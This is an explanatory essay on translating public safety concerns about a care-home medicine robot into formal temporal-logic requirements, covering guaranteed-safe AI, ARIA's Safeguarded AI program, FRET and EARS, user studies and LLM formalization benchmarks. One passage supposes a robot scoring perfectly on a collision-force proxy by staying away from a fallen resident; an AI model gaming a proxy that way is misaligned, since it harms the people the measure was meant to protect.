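# Turning the Public's Safety Concerns into Formal Requirements

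## What a formal safety requirement is, and why the public might be asked for one

A formal safety requirement is a statement about how a system may behave, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check whether the system complies. Engineers also call it a formal specification or a formal rule. They write such rules for flight controllers, medical-device software and robots that must not collide with things. Most people who live alongside these machines cannot read or write formal rules, and they express their concerns in ordinary language. Researchers in software engineering, AI safety and political science have tried many ways to turn these concerns into formal rules, and some have tested whether the people who raised the concerns can meaningfully approve the resulting rules.

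A care home might plan to lease a robot to collect tablets from a dispensary and carry them to residents' rooms. The manager asks the residents what they want from it. One says, "Don't leave people waiting for their medicine," and another says, "Don't hurt anyone." Both requests are reasonable, but a computer cannot check whether the robot meets either of them.

### Two concerns as formulas

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. It combines basic facts that are true or false at any moment, such as "a resident is asking for medicine," with operators that specify when those facts must hold. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains the two main operators with traffic lights. "Always, at most one light is green" is true if no more than one light is green now and in every later state. "Eventually, light four is yellow" is true if that light is yellow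 now or in some later state. Another common operator, "until," requires one fact to hold up to the moment another becomes true, as in "the drawer stays locked until the robot reaches the right room."

The first resident's concern then becomes:

□ (request → ◇≤30 delivery)

The square means "always," so whatever follows it must hold at every moment. The arrow means "if … then." The diamond means "eventually," and the ≤30 beside it sets a limit of 30 minutes. Together, the symbols mean that it is always true that if a resident requests medicine, the robot delivers it within 30 minutes. This common pattern is called bounded response.

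*Requirement verification in simulation-based automation testing* (2016) gives the same template with and without a time limit. Without the limit, the template requires only that the second event happen at some point, so a robot that brought the tablets months later would still comply.

What a computer checks against the rule is a trace, meaning one recorded or imagined sequence of events. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a timed trace as a function that takes any moment between the start and end of a recording and returns the set of basic facts true at that moment. Every trace either satisfies the medicine rule or violates it. Here is one of each:

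| Time | Satisfies the rule | Violates the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Resident requests medicine | Resident requests medicine |
| 9:04 | Robot leaves the dispensary | Robot leaves the dispensary |
| 9:10 | Robot takes the elevator | Robot stops behind a laundry cart |
| 9:22 | Robot delivers the medicine | Robot is still waiting |
| 9:41 | | Robot delivers the medicine |

In the right-hand column, the rule is broken once 9:30 has passed, and the late delivery does not undo the violation. A computer can detect this with little more than a timer. *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (2010) uses a clock that starts at zero when a request arrives, runs until a delivery, and then switches off. The rule holds as long as the clock never passes the limit.

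Timing requests with the stopwatch also reveals a flaw in the formula. Suppose the resident in room 4 makes a request at 9:00 and the resident in room 9 makes one at 9:05. A single delivery to room 9 stops the clock for both, because the formula doesn't specify who must receive the delivery. This is easy to fix by defining a separate request and delivery for each resident, but nobody at the residents' meeting would have thought to ask for that.

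"Don't hurt anyone" looks simpler. Its literal translation is □ ¬injury, where ¬ means "not": always, no injury. The trouble is that nobody can honestly promise this of a heavy machine that moves among frail people. A usable rule sets a probability threshold, the highest probability of a stated harm that the specification allows:

P≤0.001 [ ◇≤1 year injury ]

The part in brackets means "at some moment within the next year, the robot injures someone." The P≤0.001 in front of it means that the probability of this is at most one in a thousand, a figure chosen for illustration. No single trace can satisfy or violate such a rule, because the rule concerns all the ways the year might go, weighted by how likely each is. One year's record therefore can't settle whether a robot meets the threshold, since a robot that meets it might still break someone's hip and a dangerous one might, by luck, injure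 nobody. Across a thousand care homes whose robots are exactly at the threshold, about one home a year would see an injury, and a resident would probably want to argue about the rule in those terms.

### What a proof is worth

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for putting AI systems under rules like these. It argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, since testers can always miss a failure. The alternative it proposes has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the care home, the world model would cover the corridors, the elevator,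 the robot's brakes and how residents move about, and the two formulas would be the specification.

The phrase "relative to the world model" limits the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify that limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system complies. If each delivery is a step and ε is one in 10,000, the lower bound over 1,000 deliveries is about 90 percent, even though the proof has no flaw.

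Errors in the world model tend to show up. The framework includes monitors that check the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and the robot's own sensors can reveal that the elevator is slower than anyone assumed. But no sensor can reveal that 30 minutes was the wrong number, or that residents meant something else by "hurt." Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. People disagree about edge cases of "harm," so engineers substitute a measurable proxy, and a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against the proxy. If the proxy for injury is collision force, a robot can score perfectly by never coming near a resident who has fallen and needs the hallway clear.

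Their paper ranks specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). The medicine rule is at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. The injury rule would reach level 4 if a neural network decided what counts as an injury. The paper also sketches a robot that helps people who need support at home. The robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans," which repeats the second resident's sentence and still has to be formalized.

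A proof that a system meets a bad specification can look exactly like a proof that it meets a good one. In an example from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a language model wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labeled it "strong." But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, a care-home robot with a broken call button never violates the medicine rule, because it registers no requests.

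*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) states that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result" and retells a case that shows how this can happen. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false piece of algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

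This matters more now that machines can write proofs quickly, because the work left for people is deciding what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work of a kind that used to take experts years.

### Validation, and who can do it

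Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets a formal specification, from validation, which checks that the specification says what people wanted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, takes the distinction from classic safety engineering, in which engineers specify the properties, validate that they are desirable, build the system, and verify that it complies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates the two, placing validation under "defining the system's purpose." A robot that reaches every door in 29 minutes passes verification. But if a resident in pain thinks even ten minutes is too long, the rule has failed validation, and proving more about the robot won't fix it.

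Verification needs mathematics and computing power, while validation needs access to what people meant. Lahiri argues that only the user can supply this, because there is no independent standard for checking a specification. But he is writing about programmers and their own programs. A care home has dozens of users who may disagree with one another, as well as their relatives, the night staff, and future residents.

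A second reason to ask the public concerns authority rather than knowledge. An engineer can't look up whether one injury per thousand homes per year is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk have a fair claim to a say in it. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guaranteed safe system has a specification that encodes society's risk criteria, which should "ideally be determined by collective deliberation." They also argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier because outsiders can audit and dispute them, as regulators already dispute the assumptions behind safety cases in other industries.

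Even if one accepts all of that, experts could still draft the requirements and let the public object afterward. But only people who can read a published formula can object to it. Asking residents directly also has a weakness, because several people have to rework their words before they become a rule.

### From concern to approved rule

The path has six steps, and a different error can enter at each.

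1. Stating. Someone voices a concern. The error here is omission. Neither resident said that the robot should bring the right medicine, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention, and residents with advanced dementia may not have said anything.

2. Disambiguating. Someone picks one reading of the words. Does the wait begin when the resident presses the button, or at the time printed on the prescription? *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about "maintain a safe distance," which has no precise meaning until someone spells out the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions. The error is a silent choice: an engineer or a language model settles the question without noticing that there was one.

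3. Formalizing. Someone translates the chosen reading into logic. The error is mistranslation, and it can be hard to spot because the formula may be perfectly grammatical. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), which has service robots among its motivating cases, complains that recent work on automatic translation mostly ensures correct syntax and neglects correct meaning. The mix-up between room 4 and room 9 was an error of this kind.

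4. Setting numbers. Thirty minutes and one in a thousand have to come from somewhere. The error is an arbitrary threshold, often a placeholder that an engineer typed in early and nobody revisited.

5. Reviewing. The residents, or someone on their behalf, look at the rule and approve it or send it back. The error is false approval. Experiments have found that people often misread formal rules, and part of the trouble is affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a rule correct whether or not it is.

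6. Revising. After a complaint or an accident, someone changes the rule. The error is regression, where the fix undoes something that people had already approved. If the home tightens the limit from 30 minutes to 15, the robot may have to drive faster, and the injury rule is suddenly in doubt.

In practice, groups often return to earlier steps. When members try to choose a number, they quite often discover that they had different interpretations in mind. Errors also accumulate, since a reviewer who sees only the finished formula is unlikely to notice what somebody left out at the first meeting. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of translation from English into temporal logic, puts a round of plain-language feedback before any formal reasoning, on the grounds that formal methods cannot themselves ensure that a specification reflects human intent.

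### ARIA's program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government-sponsored funder of high-risk research, is pursuing this path through a £59 million program named Safeguarded AI. The program set out to build the components of the guaranteed-safe framework for use in areas such as energy, transport and healthcare. Its founding director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, the framework's first author.

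ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an October call for proposals, offered £3.4 million, about 6 percent of the program's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It was aimed at economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists. Its open problems included how representative groups could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and what kind of bargaining procedure could settle matters when stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. Another was how to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents of a given size may happen. Applicants did not have to show that laypeople could understand a specification. The call measured success by influence on the design and deployment of Safeguarded AI systems, and acceptable outputs included a mathematical theory or a decision procedure that a company could write into its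 bylaws.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* winners page lists six teams. Judging by their titles, two of the projects deal directly with what the public wants from a specification. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick works on aggregating people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on deliberative AI specifications. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are building a field around better formal models of society. The other three teams work on AI systems that follow the law (Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI), governance models for AI developers (Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations), and ways to verify safety without exposing private information (Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham, with Yang Zhang at the CISPA research center in Germany).

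The program then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Paying a dedicated team to develop specialized machine learning no longer looked worthwhile, because the same abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA canceled that part of the program, budgeted at £18 million, and chose to broaden the mathematical toolkit instead. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned toward cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview page, the contracts and objectives of the toolkit teams, which include the six social-science projects, did not change.

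Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the program's thesis in May 2026 and kept a role for public input. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that as machines take over proof search, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions," which people must therefore be able to understand and audit. Part of the program's work is to help stakeholders articulate their goals and requirements, including knowledge that is tacit or split among several parties, and to find ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risk. If that work succeeds, according to the thesis, specifications will reflect something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection."

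Because that standard depends on what people would endorse on reflection, rather than what they have endorsed, a developer could claim to have met it without asking anyone. It could also justify overruling people who were asked but answered in haste. Ammann does not say how to measure the gap between a specification and the considered views of the people it affects. The 2024 call included plans for a further £1 million to evaluate the societal impact of Safeguarded AI systems, with a separate call expected around late 2026. In November 2026, the only open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for cybersecurity.

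## Restricted English and sentence templates in engineering practice

Long before language models, engineers tried to make formalization more reliable by restricting the English first. Consider the sentence "The robot brings medicine to a resident with a walker." People assume the resident has the walker, because they know what walkers are for, but the grammar equally allows the robot to have it. Attempto Controlled English, a restricted English that researchers at the University of Zurich began developing in the 1990s, has a rule that a phrase beginning with "with" belongs to the verb, so the robot brings the walker. A writer who means that the resident has the walker must write "a resident who has a walker."

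Rules like this give every permitted sentence one grammatical structure, and each structure corresponds to one formula. Software can then translate by substitution, without guessing what the writer meant. Attempto's software produces first-order logic, the logic of "every," "some," "and" and "not." This logic suits facts and standing rules better than deadlines. People who specify machines mostly use narrower languages built around a single sentence form.

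### The medicine rule in EARS

The best-known sentence form came from Rolls-Royce in 2009. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, proposed five templates for high-level requirements. In all of them the writer gives any preconditions, then any trigger, then the name of the system, the word "shall," and the response. The opening word shows what kind of requirement it is. With examples from the care home, the five are:

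| Opening word | When the requirement applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Always | The robot shall stay below walking speed. |
| When | After an event | When a resident requests medicine, the robot shall deliver the medicine to that resident. |
| While | During a state | While a resident is in the elevator, the robot shall wait outside. |
| If … then | After something unwanted | If the elevator fails, then the robot shall alert a nurse. |
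| Where | Only if the system has a certain feature | Where the robot has a speaker, the robot shall announce its arrival. |

Turning "Don't leave people waiting for their medicine" into the "When" sentence requires someone to decide what starts the wait (a request, rather than the time on the prescription), who must act (the robot, rather than the night nurse) and who has to receive the medicine. Filling in the "If … then" template also requires deciding what should happen when the robot can't get through, which the residents didn't raise. Mavin and colleagues gave unwanted events their own template because, in their experience, early requirements often omit such events.

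But EARS does not require a number. "The robot shall deliver the medicine promptly" is a valid EARS sentence. So is "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations," which comes from the Rolls-Royce study. A computer cannot check that requirement until someone defines "unacceptable."

The study rewrote part of the European certification rules for aircraft engines. Thirty-six requirements became 47, because many of the originals combined several demands in one sentence, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The team counted eight kinds of problem before and after. Five kinds disappeared, including complexity and untestability, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became rarer but did not disappear. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the engineers adjusted the templates to fit the text as they worked and had the company's own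 certification expert to explain the regulation. They also warned that they had no evidence of catching requirements missing from the original.

### The same rule in NASA's FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates requirements written in restricted English into logic. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe its language, FRETish, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (2020). FRETish borrows from EARS and divides each requirement into six fields. The scope is the mode of operation in which the rule applies, and the condition activates the rule. The component is the part of the system that must comply, and "shall" marks the sentence as a requirement. The timing field specifies when the response must hold, and the response is what must be true then. Later versions add a field for probability.

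In FRETish, the medicine rule is:

Upon medicine_requested Robot shall within 30 minutes satisfy medicine_delivered

The writer can no longer use "promptly." Leaving the timing field empty would set no time limit, because FRET treats an empty field as "eventually." The writer has also left the scope empty, so the rule applies at all times, including at three in the morning and while the robot is charging. Perhaps the residents want that, but someone should ask them.

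To produce the formula, FRET reduces the sentence to a key that records which option the writer chose in each field. In this example, the key records no scope, an "upon" condition and a "within" timing. FRET then looks up the formula that NASA's developers prepared for that key and fills in the blanks with details from the writer's sentence. The developers checked these stored formulas by machine. One program generates sample traces, another uses the definition of FRETish to work out whether each trace should pass, and a third confirms that the formula gives the same answer. An error in translating the FRETish sentence into logic is therefore unlikely, and most of the remaining risk is that the writer chooses the wrong sentence.

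A recent robotics project supplies a formula of just the right shape. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on a robot that helps people get dressed. One requirement was that the robot take corrective action "in a timely manner," which they turned into "within 30 seconds." Putting the care-home facts into the formula that FRET generated for it gives:

□((¬request ∧ ○request) → ○◇≤30 delivery) ∧ (request → ◇≤30 delivery)

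The circle means "at the next moment," and ∧ means "and." The first half says that when a request appears after a moment without one, a delivery must come within 30 minutes of that change. The second half covers a request that is already present when the recording starts.

This is longer than the formula in the previous section, □(request → ◇≤30 delivery), and has a different meaning. "Upon" creates one obligation, when the request begins. FRETish also has "whenever," which creates an obligation at every moment the request is present, as the shorter formula does. The two are equivalent if a request is a single press of a button, but not if it is a call light that stays on until someone turns it off. If the robot delivers the painkillers at 9:22 and nobody turns off the light, "whenever" requires another delivery within half an hour, and further deliveries for as long as the light stays on,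 which nobody at the residents' meeting asked for.

"Upon" has a different problem, because it applies only when a condition changes from false to true. If the whole home shares one call light, and room 9 asks while the light is already on for room 4, the light doesn't change and the robot isn't required to deliver anything to room 9. The fix is again to define a separate request and delivery for each resident. This was laborious when a team used FRETish for an aircraft engine controller in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), because FRETish had no way to say "for every," so a home with 40 residents would need 40 sentences.

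### What the dressing project had to decide

Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements that earlier researchers had derived from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct FRETish sentences. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on robotic dressing to clarify vague or ambiguous wording.

Much of that wording stood for an unstated number. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five ticks of the system's clock in another. A requirement to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. A robot could meet that requirement and still miss one potential collision in ten, which the person being dressed might not consider accurate enough. The numbers came from the expert's experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory. That experience is a sensible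 guide to what a robot can do, but it isn't enough to decide what users should have to accept.

The fixed form also let FRET check whether any robot could obey all the rules at once. The check revealed a conflict among three requirements that each sound fine when read alone. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if anything was ambiguous or risky, while the other two required it to use several channels of communication before confirming.

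The checker cannot yet handle probabilities, so it drops them and checks what is left. The care home's injury rule, restated in terms of avoiding injury, requires a probability of at least 0.999 that a year passes without injury. Dropping the probability turns this into a requirement that no injuries occur at all during the year.

### How many rules fit a pattern

A language with so few sentence forms is useful only if most requirements fit one of them. The best evidence that they do comes from Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), which predates both EARS and FRET. Its opening example is a requirement that an elevator arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The requirement is easy to follow in English, but in temporal logic it takes six lines of nested "until" operators,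 which even specialists would struggle to write correctly.

One catalog provides eight patterns for requirements, each with its formula already worked out. "Absence" means that something never happens, "universality" means that something always holds, and "response" means that one event always leads to another. The writer chooses a pattern and one of five scopes over which it must hold, such as the whole run of the system or the period between two events.

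Dwyer and colleagues then gathered 555 real specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields including communication protocols, avionics and databases. Of these, 511, or 92 percent, matched a pattern. Response, universality and absence made up about four-fifths of the collection. The most common group, with 241 specifications, was responses that had to hold over the whole run. The medicine rule belongs to this group, leaving aside its time limit.

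The authors, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, but these fell outside the patterns more often than other people's did, so including them did not inflate the 92 percent match rate. The more serious limit for public concerns is that the collection held only what specialists had thought worth writing down for a verification tool, so a concern such as "Treat my mother with respect" would not have been counted. The 92 percent shows that a few sentence forms cover most of what engineers formalize, which may be a small part of what residents care about.

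A flaw in a pattern can also affect everyone who uses it. The catalog warns that its response pattern does not pair each request with its own delivery, so it allows the earlier mix-up between rooms 4 and 9.

### Naturalness, precision and expressive power

Attempto and FRETish are two of many controlled natural languages. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 based on English, dating from 1930 onward. Their designers wanted to help people with different native languages understand one another, make translation easier, or express formal notation in readable English.

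Kuhn rates languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Ordinary English gets the top score for expressiveness and naturalness and the bottom score for precision and simplicity. Propositional logic, which has little more than "and," "or" and "not," gets the reverse. The 100 languages are scattered between these extremes, and Kuhn finds no strong dependency between any two of the scales. In practice, though, designers keep having to trade one quality for another. EARS stays close to ordinary engineering prose but leaves "unacceptable" undefined, while FRETish defines everything but reads like a completed form.

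Under Kuhn's definition, a controlled language must also stay close enough to ordinary language that people who speak the ordinary language can mostly understand it without training. Testing people is the way to find out whether a particular controlled language meets that condition.

### Tests with people

Kuhn tested how well people understand Attempto, a controlled English, in *The Understandability of OWL Statements in Controlled English* (2013). Sixty-four people without training in computer science or logic judged whether statements about pictures of small worlds were true. Some statements were in controlled English and others were in a formal-style notation built from keywords, in which "every nurse is a person" becomes something like "nurse SubTypeOf person." People judged the English statements more accurately, needed less time to learn the language, and liked it better. However,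 the statements described only categories and relationships, not deadlines or the order of events.

In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties* (2020), Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun tested how well people understand rules about time. They ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, all students on software engineering courses, and assigned each person at random to one of three notations: temporal logic, the property patterns, or a language for querying streams of events. In both experiments, the patterns were the easiest to understand and temporal logic was the hardest. Kuhn tested people without technical training, but on rules that didn't involve time. The residents of a care home need rules about time that people without technical training can understand, and neither study tested that.

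Writing formal requirements is a different skill from reading them. Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015) built *VISPEC*, a graphical tool in which users assemble a rule from blocks on a timeline and set its time limits by filling in blanks in sentences. The software then writes the formula. They tested it on 20 students with little or no experience of requirements, most of them in engineering, and on ten people from industry who worked with requirements. After a 90-second tutorial, participants had up to 45 minutes to formalize ten statements about a car. Experts in formal methods graded the results from 1 to 5.

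The students averaged 4.43 and the industry group 4.76. These marks are high, but a 4 still meant that the formula had an error that debugging software could repair, and a 3, the passing mark, meant that it had one an expert could easily fix. Hoxha and colleagues assumed that untrained people would fail to write the formulas by hand, so they didn't test this for comparison. The statements were also already precise, such as "In the first 40 seconds, vehicle speed should always be less than 160." Participants never had to work out what somebody meant or choose a number, so the study covers the formalizing step but not the harder steps before it.

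One task separated the groups clearly. It required speed to go over 80 "and then" engine speed to stay high, whereas an earlier task had said that "if" speed goes over 80, "then" engine speed should stay high. The difference is easy to miss, but it changes when the requirement is met. On a day when no resident asks for a delivery, "If a resident asks, then the robot delivers" holds, but "A resident asks, and then the robot delivers" is violated. Hoxha and colleagues also found no link between how long people spent on a step and whether they got it right, which suggested to them that participants didn't notice their own mistakes.

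### When a sentence only looks like English

The main objection to restricted English is that people can misread it without noticing. A resident who is shown a formula knows to ask for help because it looks foreign, but a FRETish sentence looks readable. A whole room may confidently approve "Whenever a resident has requested medicine, the robot shall deliver it within 30 minutes" without meaning to agree to repeated doses.

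The dressing project's requirements also use "immediately," which in FRETish means at the same tick of a logical clock as the triggering event. This doesn't establish that the physical robot reacts without delay. Two different requirements also ended up as the same sentence. One required the robot to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and the other required it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. The shared sentence covers only stopping the feedback, and a reader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell that anything was missing.

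FRET's developers know about the problem and built much of the tool to address it. For each requirement, the editor shows a fuller explanation in English and a diagram of when the rule applies. The tool also has a simulator, where the writer can switch facts on and off along a timeline and see whether the rule still holds. A writer who simulated the stuck call light would see the second delivery become due.

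Users have mostly been positive. The industrial partner on the aircraft engine project found the FRETish requirements "much more clear" than the originals and said that the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning." Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first with the "semantic nuances" of the fields, but became effective quite quickly because their requirements kept following the same few patterns. Those developers had a whole project in which to practice, whereas a resident may see only one such sentence in a lifetime, at a meeting with little time to study it.

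Ordinary English is no safer than restricted English. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, asked three experts to list every reasonable reading of some real engineering requirements. One requirement, from a set written for a medical ventilator, had 64 readings. A FRETish sentence has one meaning, which anyone can look up.

The documented meaning of FRETish sentences is a good reason for engineers to write in FRETish, but a weaker reason for asking the public to approve the sentences unaided, because it protects only readers who know they need to check it. Even among specialists, Chakraborty and colleagues didn't rely on the sentences being self-explanatory. Two experts reviewed each one, one who knew dressing and one who knew FRET. A care home could do the same, with residents in the first role and, in the second, someone who can explain what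 words such as "whenever" mean in FRETish.

### Templates as a step for language models

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) point out that writing restricted English requires knowing the template language, the assumptions behind it and the cases where it fails. They prefer to have language models translate free text directly into logic. In *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) discuss controlled language mainly under historical and foundational work, as if it were outdated.

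Language models have since been used to write restricted English. Mendoza and colleagues, who include researchers at NASA's Ames center, built a system called ARTEMIS in which a language model rewrites a free-text requirement in FRETish or a similar pattern language, and fixed rules translate the result into temporal logic. They reason that language models handle English better than formulas. With one of the two models tested, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best rival method. A rival that used the same patterns, written as logic instead of sentences, also did worse than ARTEMIS, so the gain seems to come from the English-like form and not just from having fewer options.

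Other designs use an intermediate step that residents would never read. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) has a language model break each requirement into a tree of scopes, relations and basic facts before any formula appears. A tree may serve the software just as well, but it does not give laypeople a sentence they can dispute, which is the one benefit restricted English offers them.

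ARTEMIS also exposes the kind of ambiguity found in the stuck call light example. Given an autopilot requirement that begins "Exceeding sensor limits," the model proposed both "upon limit" and "whenever limit." The software then shows the user example traces on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one. In the evaluation, however, a program took the user's place and answered according to a specification that experts had already approved.

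## Benchmark tests of language models that turn plain statements into formal rules

ARTEMIS starts from individual requirements that engineers have already written. Other systems use a language model for more of the steps, including finding the requirements in ordinary prose. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Scores have risen quickly, but their meaning depends on who wrote the tasks and what counted as a right answer.

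### From a description to a query

A pipeline from April 2026 covers most of the steps from plain language to formal requirements. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, by a team in Milan, starts with a plain description of how a robot and people work together and produces queries for UPPAAL, a tool that checks models of timed systems. One test scenario involves a robot that delivers coffee.

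Suppose the care home gave the pipeline this description: "The robot brings medicine to residents who ask for it. It mustn't leave people waiting or hurt anyone, and it should treat residents kindly."

A language model first splits the text into single requirements: the robot brings medicine on request, nobody waits too long, nobody gets hurt, the robot is kind. A second prompt then removes the requirements that UPPAAL can't check. It removes kindness because nothing in the simulated care home measures it. It might also remove "Don't hurt anyone", since the Milan team's simulations can't detect physical damage. This step could therefore exclude a resident's most serious concern simply because the simulation can't check it.

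The next job is to attach the remaining words to quantities that the simulation contains. "Waiting" becomes a clock that starts when a resident asks for medicine. If the simulation does record injuries, the language model can then write two queries, with a year expressed in minutes:

P[<=525600](<> wait > 30)

P[<=525600](<> injury)

<> is the keyboard form of the "eventually" diamond. The first query is for the probability that someone's wait exceeds 30 minutes at some point in the year. UPPAAL estimates this probability by simulating many runs, and a person then compares the estimate with the probability threshold.

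Finally, UPPAAL checks that each query is grammatical, and a language model evaluates whether it has the intended meaning. The Milan team leaves automatic repair of bad queries to future work.

To test the pipeline, the team wrote 71 requirements by hand for three scenarios and ran each stage with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The splitting stage did worst, missing 28 of the 71. The missed requirements were often guarantees that a task would finish or ways of detecting a failure, and in one scenario the stage left out battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that the text didn't contain, such as a safe following distance. The filter sorted 63 of the 71 correctly.

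In the translation stage, 69 of 72 queries were grammatical, but only 25 matched the reference answer exactly. The language-model judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, which raised the score from 34.7 to 77.8 percent. Many of those are surely correct, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A." But the judge accepted all 25 of the differently worded queries in the factory scenario and only 6 of 19 in the other two. The higher score therefore depends heavily on one scenario and on a judge that was itself Gemini.

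Each stage started from the team's reference answers, not the previous stage's output. If errors at the three stages were independent, multiplying the success rates suggests that about 44 percent of checkable requirements would come through all three correctly. The largest loss is at the splitting stage, before a reviewer has any formula to inspect.

### Tracing a failed test to a sentence

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, another system from the same month, which adds the repair step. It writes specifications for small programs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs.

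One task is to find the most frequent number in a list. The language model splits it into three requirements: the list isn't empty, no other number appears more often than the answer, and a rule settles ties. It writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test checks. Some tests give a correct answer that the specification should accept, while others give a wrong answer or an invalid input that it should reject. In the list 1, 2, both numbers appear once and the tie rule picks 1. If the draft specification accepts 2, the record shows that the failed test checks the tie rule, and the language model rewrites only that clause. Once every test passes, the language model tries to invent new tests that break the specification.

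In a care home, if a test showed that the person in room 9 could wait forever, such a record would help someone trace the problem to the statement "Don't leave people waiting for their medicine" and consult the resident who said it.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5 got 59.0 percent of the specifications right when it wrote them directly and 86.6 percent with the full method. It got 72.2 percent when it judged and revised its own work without tests, and 73.8 percent with tests but without the split into requirements. The split mattered even more for a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Adding tests without the split lowered its score from 29.3 to 20.9 percent, while the full method raised it to 50.3 percent. Weaker models apparently can't make much use of a failed test unless it is linked to a specific requirement.

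VeriSpecGen gets the correct answers its tests need by running a program that a language model has written. This works for a task like finding the most frequent number in a list, but a program can't work out how long is too long to wait for a painkiller.

### nl2spec and its successors

The best-known early system, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), let users correct its translations. A language model returned a formula in temporal logic and a list matching phrases in the sentence to pieces of the formula. The software queried the model several times and showed the most common version of each piece, with the alternatives in a menu. After correcting a piece, the user could run the translation again.

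Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate into formal rules, using letters in place of real events. OpenAI's Codex translated 16 of them (44 percent) correctly at the first attempt, and its total rose to 31 (86 percent) after at most three rounds of corrections. The best of the older tools in the comparison translated two correctly.

One obvious mistake was to translate "Whenever a holds, b holds as well" as "a and b always hold." In the care home, the same mistake would turn "Whenever a resident is in the elevator, the robot waits outside" into a rule that a resident is always in the elevator and the robot is always outside it. Another sentence, "Once a happened, b won't happen again," still had no correct translation after three rounds. A resident could easily say something of that form, such as "Once I've refused a tablet, don't bring it again."

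The 86 percent figure depended on corrections made by Cosler and colleagues, who could read temporal logic. An edit could involve typing a fragment such as "b | X b," which means "b now or at the next step." The result shows that experts can repair a translation quickly, but it does not show whether non-experts could.

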